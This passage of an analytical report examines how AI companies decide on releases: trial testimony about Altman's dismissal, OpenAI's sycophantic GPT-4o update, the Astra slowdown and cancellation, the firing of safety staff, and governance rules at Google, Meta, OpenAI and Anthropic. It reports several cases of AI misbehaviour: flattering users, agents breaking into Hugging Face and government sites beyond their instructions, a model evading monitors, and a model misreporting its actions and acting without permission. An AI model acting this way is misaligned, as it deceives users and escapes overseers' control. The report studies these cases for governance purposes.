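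### Murati's part in the dismissal and the return

In the autumn of 2023 Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors, accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified that most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions about him "disappear". On 16 November four directors, including Sutskever, signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive.

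Murati almost immediately began working for Altman's return. Field reports that she exchanged 78 text messages with him over 14 hours, and told him she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could "help undo this". The directors replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Murati was then the first of more than 750 employees to sign a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

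Toner thought Murati had failed to stand by a decision she had helped bring about. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". She also described Murati as "strikingly unsupportive" and uninterested in telling her staff that her own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in the decision.

Murati explained that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She also testified that the directors' process had been neither trustworthy nor transparent. She gave the same reason at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, saying that OpenAI would probably have broken up if she hadn't acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026).

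Her conduct is less contradictory than it looks, because someone can believe both that a chief executive manages badly and that removing him overnight will destroy the company. Sutskever also changed sides and gave the same reason.

It is harder to tell whether Murati acted out of self-interest. She already had the top job, and an ambitious person might have tried to keep it by supporting the directors who gave it to her. But she would have led a company whose staff were threatening to leave, and they might have turned on her if they had learned what she gave Sutskever. By the time she signed the letter, the directors had also decided to replace her, so opposing them no longer put her job at risk. She signed first, so she doesn't seem to have been waiting to see which side would win, although hundreds of colleagues had already shown their support for Altman online.

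Her messages show what she was trying to bring about, but not whether she was trying to save the company or her career, because she wrote them to Altman, Nadella and other people whose goodwill she would need if Altman won. Sutskever's motives are also hard to determine. He held about $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares, which would have lost much of their value if the company had collapsed, but he testified that he wasn't worried about them.

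Whatever her reasons, outsiders could learn very little about her private position from her public one. Anyone who saw her name at the top of the letter would have assumed she had confidence in Altman.

### Replies from Altman and OpenAI

Altman spent about four hours on the stand, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). He has insisted since Musk sued that Musk wants revenge for not becoming OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk sued out of resentment and to damage a competitor to his own AI company, xAI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). When The Verge asked Altman why the directors had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for them.

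OpenAI's lawyers answered the allegations about safety review more directly when they questioned the people who had made them. One of the lawyers, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever about the part of his memo on GPT-4 Turbo. He conceded that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed a review. He had thought he knew at the time, but only from what others had told him, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

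Toner faced questions about how the directors reached the decision to dismiss Altman. Field and Lopatto (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that the directors didn't hear Altman's or Brockman's side or look at their personnel files. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. These are good criticisms of the dismissal, but they don't show that the safety board approved all three enhancements to GPT-4 or that Kwon exempted GPT-4 Turbo.

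OpenAI's new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. McCauley's testimony doesn't entirely contradict this finding, because the release incidents she confirmed concerned what Altman had said or failed to say, not whether the models were dangerous. But directors can hardly judge whether a release is safe if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them about how it was reviewed.

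In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict doesn't establish whether Altman told Murati the truth, because the jury was deciding claims about a charity's mission and money. The judge told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety of AI". The defence had also argued that Musk sued too late, and a late claim fails even if the jurors distrust the defendant. According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft's lawyer got Musk to confirm that he had made a statement about Microsoft before the period covered by the legal time limit.

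### Several witnesses, few sources

Murati, Sutskever and McCauley all gave evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, but their accounts are not independent. Sutskever got his information from Murati and "fully believed" it. McCauley said the directors had seen screenshots, and those in Sutskever's memo came from Murati. If Murati misunderstood Altman, Sutskever and McCauley repeated her mistake. Kwon's written reply is the best independent support for her account, because he wrote it before anyone had been fired or sued.

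The witnesses also had their own interests. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies that compete with OpenAI, while Toner and McCauley had to defend Altman's failed dismissal. But Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, which makes his criticism of Altman somewhat more believable. He was also willing to admit the weaknesses in his memo. Toner had told much the same story in 2024 without being under oath. That consistency makes her more credible, but it also means her sworn testimony added less new evidence than one might expect.

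Oaths and hostile questioning should make witnesses more careful, but the public learned of their testimony mostly from reporters, whose accounts sometimes conflicted. Khaleej Times reported that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* applied the phrase to Musk. Khaleej Times is probably right, because Murati's 2022 document complained to Altman of "chaos and churn".

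Lawyers for both sides chose which parts of the record the jury would see, and they had reason to choose what helped their case. In *The truth Elon left out* (January 2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal. The testimony covers releases from 2022 and 2023, before OpenAI published its safety framework, so it is poor evidence of how the company reviews models now. It is also a poor guide to the company's usual practice in those years, because OpenAI released many other models and features then, and Musk's lawyers had no reason to ask about any that the safety board had reviewed without incident.

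## What companies and departing staff say about release decisions

The witnesses in Musk's lawsuit described releases from 2022 and 2023. For later releases, outsiders depend on company posts, leaks to journalists, and letters and essays by former staff. Some of this evidence is recent and detailed, but nobody gave it under oath or faced hostile questions about it.

### The flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published a longer explanation on 2 May.

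OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks an update had to pass. Staff ran automated tests of its abilities and safety. Experienced testers talked to it at length in what the company informally called "vibe checks". OpenAI then gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users.

OpenAI's update did well in automated tests, and users liked it, but some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. No test measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to hold the update back on the testers' impressions alone. The company released it and later described this as "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers.

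The users' approval should not have reassured anyone, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten has a serious flattery problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a flaw from 10% to 25%. If users like 90% of the flawed updates but only 70% of the sound ones, their approval raises the chance further, to 30%. OpenAI treated the approval as a reason to discount the testers' warning, but the approval slightly strengthened that warning. The company had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the training rewarded much the same thing that the user test measured.

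A badly weighted rule is therefore enough to explain the launch. The quick withdrawal also fits an honest mistake, since OpenAI reversed the decision within days of seeing the results. But the company wrote "we" throughout and didn't say who made the decision, whether anyone had promised a launch date, or how hard the testers pressed their objection. A product manager whose bonus depended on usage would also have wanted the users' ratings to outweigh the testers' doubts, and the published account would read the same. The admission that testers had raised concerns is the most credible part of the account, because OpenAI could have avoided embarrassment by leaving it out.

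Like Boisjoly before the Challenger launch, the testers couldn't put a number on their concern. OpenAI promised that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block future launches, even if the evidence was only qualitative. This helps testers with sound instincts, but it would also help a rival who wanted to delay a colleague's launch, because he could say that the model felt wrong and nobody could easily show that he was insincere.

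### Slowing Astra

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI twice chose caution. On 7 August, a few weeks after its agents had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Every earlier model had been at least one level lower, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

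OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its tighter research security had brought "great cost and delays". Monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, stayed on hold until 28 August.

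The pause was short. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

The rule seems to have helped the cautious side by putting the burden of proof on those who wanted to release. OpenAI's evaluators only had to report that they couldn't rule out the danger, whereas the engineers who doubted Challenger and Starliner felt they had to prove that a flight was dangerous. A written rule also gives executives some protection when they delay a product, since they can tell disappointed colleagues that they had no choice.

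However, fear of blame would have led to the same decision. After the break-in, anyone who let a more capable model run without extra controls would have been easy to blame if that model had also attacked somebody. OpenAI's caution in August therefore doesn't show how the same people would apply the rule after a year without incidents. Companies also have a commercial reason to announce that a product is alarmingly powerful. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article, joked that comparing new models to nuclear explosions had almost become part of OpenAI's corporate culture. Publicity alone doesn't explain the pause well, though, because OpenAI could have had the headlines without holding back its largest training run.

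In its three posts on the slowdown, OpenAI mentions internal evaluations and expert assessments but doesn't say who recommended or approved the decision. Constantin quotes Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, who was proud that OpenAI was "erring on the side of caution". His comment shows that at least one safety researcher agreed with the decision, but not that safety staff made it.

On 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model. The revision said more about the limits of the alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It added that a lack of observed failures didn't establish that the model was reliable in every setting. The people who approved the release may have known this already, but if they didn't, the revision came too late to inform their decision.

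### The cancelled successor

On 28 September OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to Zeff's (2026) Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

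Researchers raised the problem, and Jain explained the decision in public. The reports don't show whether she made the decision, recommended it to Altman, or announced it after he or the board had made it. If Jain could stop the launch herself, the safety staff have a good deal of power, but if Altman stopped it because their evidence persuaded him, they have only as much as he chooses to give them.

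In 2025 OpenAI gave favourable metrics more weight than testers' unease, but in 2026 researchers' concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra prevailed. The cases differ because Astra had performed poorly on tests that measured the problem, deception. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had also promised to treat deception, among other faults, as a reason to block a launch. That promise may have worked as intended, but nobody has said publicly that it determined the 2026 decision.

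OpenAI also had outside reasons to be seen holding back. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the company announced the decision the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The previous week, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites. Altman, its chief executive, was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. An executive who pressed for the launch would have contradicted him and risked embarrassing him in Washington, so someone protecting their career would have recommended cancelling, as would a sincere safety researcher.

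### One team or several

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and gave its work to senior staff in other teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and noted that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. The next day OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

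The two sides mostly agree about who does the work but disagree about whether to call those people a team. Under the new arrangement, a cyber specialist who works beside the people building the model might spot a problem earlier, but she might also depend on them for her next promotion. If only Jain sees all the results together, any mistake she makes or pressure she faces affects the whole assessment.

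About a week after the reported reorganisation, OpenAI's evaluators judged that Astra might be at the Critical level, and the company slowed its work. This is only a rough check on the reorganisation's effects, but it didn't prevent that warning from reaching the people who decided to slow the work.

OpenAI had already dissolved another safety team in 2024. The Superalignment team, which studied how to control future systems, was broken up almost as soon as its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Lawfare quotes Leike's complaint that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". CNN (2026) cited a report that OpenAI had also disbanded its "mission alignment" team, created in 2024. Ali and colleagues found that reorganisations can unintentionally cut ethics staff off from their allies. These changes would be stronger evidence of hostility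 to safety work if OpenAI's product teams had stayed the same for years, but the published accounts don't compare the two.

### The man who led the launch reports

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October 2026 after three and a half years there. He had led work on transparency in the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). 爱范儿 reports that he also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework. He had overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier model launches, so he was well placed to compare the company's rules with its practice.

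Robinson argued in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", as quoted in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thought the main problem was OpenAI's culture, and that new rules or laws would not be enough to solve it. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI responded that it was continuing to improve its safety measures.

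新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article that paraphrases the essay at length, adds some of his reasons. Robinson had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe, and staff were so busy rushing towards the next launch that they rarely had time to consider major changes. He also described how a monitoring system raised an alarm about a model in training, but nobody stopped the run for two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had written that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that such an alarm was false. The incident may have prompted that rule, but if it happened afterwards, staff broke the rule by two hours.

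Robinson blamed haste, optimism and inexperience, and did not mention internal politics. Those three causes could produce reckless launches even if every executive put the company's goals first. His omission is modest evidence against a political explanation, because someone who had watched colleagues manoeuvre through twelve launches might be expected to mention it. But he could have left it out to spare former colleagues or avoid a lawsuit, and he may not have attended the meetings where executives made the decisions.

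His essay came weeks after he had advertised for an editor to work on safety transparency, according to 新智元. He could have changed his mind about the company during September, or wanted to leave his team fully staffed. He had also helped write the framework and reports whose setting he was now criticising. This makes him more credible, because the criticism reflects partly on his own work. But anyone responsible for safety reports would be easier to blame for a later disaster if he had stayed silent.

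### A petition and three dismissals

Some employees who stayed were also concerned about speed. At OpenAI, 394 employees signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to a letter by three former colleagues. Signing with others is safer, so employees may support a petition whose views they would not express alone, but some may sign only because the petition is popular. If they signed after Altman had called for a slowdown, they were agreeing with their chief executive, and the number of signatures is little evidence of how willing they would be to oppose him.

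The three former colleagues were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, safety staff whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni worked on alignment tests and on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang helped lead the programme that prepared arguments that a system was safe.

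OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, "breaking the trust essential to our work". It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several clear violations of its policies. It didn't link the dismissals to METR or the investigation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and denied dismissing the three for raising safety concerns or speaking out.

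Companies have good reason to enforce confidentiality rules. Safety staff see unreleased models, security weaknesses and other companies' confidential plans, and nobody would give them that access if they could freely share what they saw. An employer may also be unable to publish its evidence without exposing the information it wants to protect or inviting a lawsuit.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their version in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* denies that they leaked to the press and says they followed the company's working norms at the time. Korbak said OpenAI had told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but that communicating with METR was his job and the company was still writing its policies for the investigation while he did it. Balesni said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details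 before sharing documents. Wang had opened an executive's sensitive email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked, and that she reported her mistake within minutes.

These accounts differ mainly over whether the conduct was a serious offence. Wang agrees that she opened the email, and Korbak agrees that he was in close contact with METR. The public can't settle the disagreement without knowing what information they shared and how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things. Selective enforcement would be the clearest sign of politics. If dozens of people had shared comparable material and only the three lost their jobs, the rule would look like a pretext. OpenAI's explanation would be much more credible if it had also dismissed product staff for the same conduct. According to 爱范儿, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief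 futurist until July, didn't think safety researchers should be free to reveal any technical secret, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step.

The effect on release decisions depends more on what the remaining staff believe than on OpenAI's motive. Korbak and others wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to, because conduct that seemed normal one month had led to dismissal the next. Even a fair dismissal could have this effect if staff don't know what conduct is prohibited. A researcher who finds a worrying result might then wait for written permission before discussing it with an outside evaluator, and the model might launch in the meantime.

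Their evidence for this fear is second-hand, however, since they no longer work at OpenAI. OpenAI also cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers objected, only days before news of the dismissals broke. No published account connects the two events. The cancellation is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI punishes all objections, but three safety researchers left believing that it doesn't welcome them.

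### Who chooses to speak

Companies choose which of their release decisions to describe. OpenAI published three posts about slowing Astra but said little about why it dismissed three people. Each post may be accurate, but together they give a flattering picture, because restraint makes better publicity than personnel disputes.

People who leave are no more representative. Someone who thinks the reviews work well has little reason to write an essay about them, and employees who leave for a better salary seldom say so publicly. The reasons leavers give also vary. When the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026, she objected to its plans for advertising, according to CNN. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in a letter the same month that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting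 OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't give his specific reason for leaving, so his letter can't be matched to any release.

Money makes departing employees' criticism harder to judge. 爱范儿 reports that some readers of Robinson's essay wanted every departing critic to disclose how many shares they held and how many they had sold. Someone who has sold their shares can criticize the company without losing money, whether or not they are sincere. Criticism from someone who still holds shares is more believable, because they lose money if it lowers the company's value. Resigning on principle may also improve someone's reputation and help them find work at a research institute or a rival company.

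Specific claims from companies or departing staff deserve more weight than general ones because others can check them. Leike's complaint about computing power, for example, can be checked against OpenAI's records of what his team requested and received. Statements that damage the speaker, such as OpenAI's admission about the GPT-4o testers and Wang's about the email, also deserve more weight.

### Google before and after ChatGPT

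Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner reported in The Wall Street Journal that two of the chatbot's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, repeatedly asked Google to let outsiders use it. Executives refused, saying at least once that it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 to start their own company. CNBC reported that soon after ChatGPT appeared, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to be more careful than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose.

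In January 2023, Nico Grant reported in The New York Times that Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to speed up reviews of whether its AI products were fair and ethical. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public that March.

Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg interviewed current and former Google employees and saw internal messages about the launch of its chatbot, Bard. One tester called Bard a "pathological liar". Another complained that its advice on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. According to their sources, Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on responsible AI, overruled an assessment by members of her own team that Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that the decision had not been solely hers. She said she had added risks to the team's list and passed it to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved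 a limited experimental launch.

This is the fullest public account of who took part in any of these decisions, and it exists because employees talked to reporters:

| Decision | Who raised concerns | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Google launches Bard, March 2023 | Members of the responsible AI team | A group of senior leaders, according to Gennai |
| OpenAI launches the GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers | Not public |
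| OpenAI slows Astra, August 2026 | Staff who evaluated the model | Not public |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers who tested the model | Not public |

Gennai's reply may be entirely true, and sending a disputed assessment to senior leaders is a reasonable procedure, but it also spread the responsibility. In Alba and Love's version one person overruled the reviewers, while in Gennai's a group reached a judgement. Both someone who wanted to avoid blame and someone who had followed the proper process would prefer the second version.

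### Meta's two AI organisations

Meta's release of Llama 4 offers more evidence of rivalry between companies than of danger from the models. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high rank on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked far lower, and LMArena complained that Meta should have made the difference clearer. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that his staff had trained the models on test questions.

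Al-Dahle's product-focused organisation, GenAI, had grown while Meta's older research laboratory, FAIR, declined. That month, some insiders told Sharon Goldman of Fortune that FAIR was dying slowly, but Meta disputed this. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who founded FAIR and had just left Meta, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the GenAI organisation.

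LeCun was well placed to know, but he was far from neutral. He had built the laboratory that lost out to GenAI, had long argued that language models were the wrong route to human-level intelligence, and was starting a company to pursue a different one. His account supports the view that managers made a weak model look better than it was to protect their standing. But a better ranking also helped Meta against its competitors, so the choice served the company's short-term interest as well as the managers' own.

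The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had delayed its largest Llama 4 model because engineers were struggling to improve it, and that senior executives blamed the team. Such blame means a rival can gain from a colleague's failure, as in Delgado-Vega and Shaver's model, but no published account shows that anyone at FAIR withheld help from the Llama 4 team.

### How much competition explains

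Most people who leave AI companies in protest blame the race between the companies and seldom mention colleagues' ambitions. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, called the race "a very risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025). A researcher who resigned in September 2026 after working at OpenAI and Anthropic thought that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first". According to Fortune (2026), he said they believed no rival would act as responsibly as they would. Saunders calls this reasoning "racing".

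Competition best explains Google's change of course. Google already had the technology and had doubts about it, but it changed its standards within weeks of a competitor's success. Competition also explains why Meta wanted a high ranking and why Robinson's colleagues were always rushing.

But competition may have worked at Google partly by changing what managers feared. In the earlier example, a sound launch earned 10 and a flawed one lost 190, so the company could accept a risk of up to 5%. A manager who expected little blame for delay counted only a tenth of the gain and stopped at about 0.5%. Suppose a competitor's success makes a sound launch worth 30 instead of 10. The company could then accept a risk of up to 14%, but a manager who still counts only a tenth of the gain would accept just 1.6%. He would accept 14% only if he also expected full blame for being late. With these invented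 numbers, the larger gain triples the risk he will accept, and the change in blame then multiplies it by almost nine.

If that is roughly what happened, Google's earlier caution and later hurry were both partly self-protective. Dean's remark about reputation fits this reading, but it fits honest concern for the company equally well, because managers can legitimately protect their company's reputation.

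Competition explains less well why companies in the same market behave differently. Google held its chatbot back while OpenAI released one, although each could guess that others were working on similar systems. The researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's had. If he was right, people with different beliefs ended up working at much the same pace. That supports competition as an explanation for their speed, but not for how a company handles a warning.

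Competition also doesn't explain why OpenAI released one model and cancelled another in September 2026. When it released GPT-6 Astra on the 3rd, OpenAI admitted in its safety report that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because that model was less honest about its actions. Both problems affected whether people could tell what a model was doing, and OpenAI had much the same competitors on both dates.

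Legitimate reasons could explain why OpenAI treated the two models differently. GPT-6 Astra was much more capable than its predecessor and had done better on OpenAI's alignment tests, while GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse. OpenAI also had less to lose by skipping GPT-6.1 Astra, because it was already selling the model that GPT-6.1 Astra improved on. But by late September, OpenAI had disclosed more misconduct by its agents, Altman had called for a slowdown, and the White House was about to host the industry's leaders. An executive who cared only about his own position would therefore have found the first model much easier to approve than the second.

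## Who may approve or stop a release under company rules and law

OpenAI hasn't said who cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but its published rules show who had the power to. Such rules can restrain internal politics or create new opportunities for it. They may let someone obstruct a rival colleague's launch, reward people for approving a release without real review, or help the decision-maker shift the blame.

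### OpenAI's advisers and its board

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews models that might be dangerous in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, or by speeding up AI research. Staff test the model and send the results to the group, which may ask for deeper tests before judging whether the model has reached the High or Critical level in any of these fields. If it has, staff write a second report on its safeguards. The group then recommends a launch, asks for more evidence, or proposes stricter conditions. The tracked fields do not include flattery, the fault in the 2025 update to GPT-4o.

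OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. The company's leaders can also decide without hearing from the group at all, because the framework doesn't allow it to "filibuster". A member therefore can't make a colleague miss a launch date by delaying the group's opinion. But leaders in a hurry can use the same clause to bypass a sincere reviewer who needs another week.

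The group is more at risk of approving a release just to please OpenAI's leaders. They appoint its members for one-year terms and may reappoint them. They also appoint the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. Members who want another term have a reason to tell the leaders what they hope to hear, as in Prendergast's model of yes-men. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That is sensible, but it gives timid members an excuse to ask for very little.

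After an accident, the chief executive could cite the group's advice, and the group could answer that it only advised. He could also have designated someone else to decide. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, people who delegated an unfair choice avoided most of the punishment for it. A busy chief executive also has honest reasons to delegate, so the clause allows blame avoidance but doesn't prove it.

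OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may request a summary. It doesn't commit to recording minority views, so if two of six members object, the board might read only a recommendation to launch.

OpenAI's board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The company's restructuring in October 2025 gave the committee a more explicit power. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its members sit on the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and aren't competing for management jobs, so they have less to gain from obstructing or pleasing an executive. But they still depend on what managers tell them. OpenAI's earlier directors discovered one false claim about a safety board approval only because somebody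 asked for the documents. Directors who fear blame may also avoid asking for reports so that they can't be faulted for ignoring them.

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious monitoring alarms, nobody has to persuade an executive to pause the work. However, the safety, security and research teams decide whether an alarm is false, and the research team's own work is at stake.

OpenAI was applying some of these rules while rewriting them. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 the company said Astra might have reached that level, and on 18 August Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was still under way. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce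 structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run. The company was still working on a framework for those documents. Unfinished rules may have been unavoidable with a new kind of model, but they leave more to the judgement of the people deciding, which gives ambition and fear more room to influence the result.

### Anthropic's officer and its trust

Anthropic gives a named person more of the responsibility. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models on the basis of the company's risk assessments. The officer and the chief executive together make the "ultimate determination" of whether an assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. If both must agree, the officer has a veto and could use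 it against a rival. If the chief executive prevails, the officer is only an adviser.

The officer also interprets the policy, oversees the resources to carry it out, reviews major contracts and receives reports of violations. Someone with these powers could slow a colleague's project without refusing it. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder is harder to intimidate than a hired reviewer, but probably stands to gain far more money if the company succeeds. The policy doesn't bar the officer from owning shares or running research, whereas the European code bars its risk monitor from running research.

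The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a second check. Its trustees own no shares in Anthropic, and the company designed it to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on its models and collect criticism of it from colleagues. After the chief executive and the officer approve the report, they must send it to the board and the Trust, along with their decisions and the criticism.

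This makes it riskier for an officer to approve a launch as a formality, because the directors would have any serious warning that the officer overrode. A list of signatures would not give them that evidence. At least 200 employees also receive the full report and could notice if an objection were missing. The arrangement is weaker if staff withhold criticism, which they might do because the chief executive also reads it. The policy guarantees anonymity for reports of violations but not for this feedback.

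Anthropic's board and the Trust mostly review decisions after they are made, so they can influence the next decision more easily than the one under review. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every launch, although it must publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. For a riskier model that it uses only internally, it has 30 days to do so after determining that the risk is significantly higher.

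Staff who suspect a violation can report it to the officer or to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer. They must be able to take complaints about the officer to at least one director. The board hears about reports every quarter, including those that investigators could not substantiate. Someone who has lost an argument can therefore raise a concern without going through the person who prevailed. A rival could misuse the process to harass a colleague, but a complaint doesn't by itself stop a launch, so it would cause little delay.

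Anthropic also commits to reporting significant departures from the safeguards it has described, and it has done so before. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists several shortfalls from the policy's first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and others that omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. This was a reasonable change, but standards can also slip gradually through changes like this, as they did at NASA, where engineers formally recorded each new level of O-ring damage they accepted. Publishing the exceptions at least lets outsiders see how a rule is changing.

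### The February 2026 revision

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment, and the company now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or that are helping to double the pace of AI progress.

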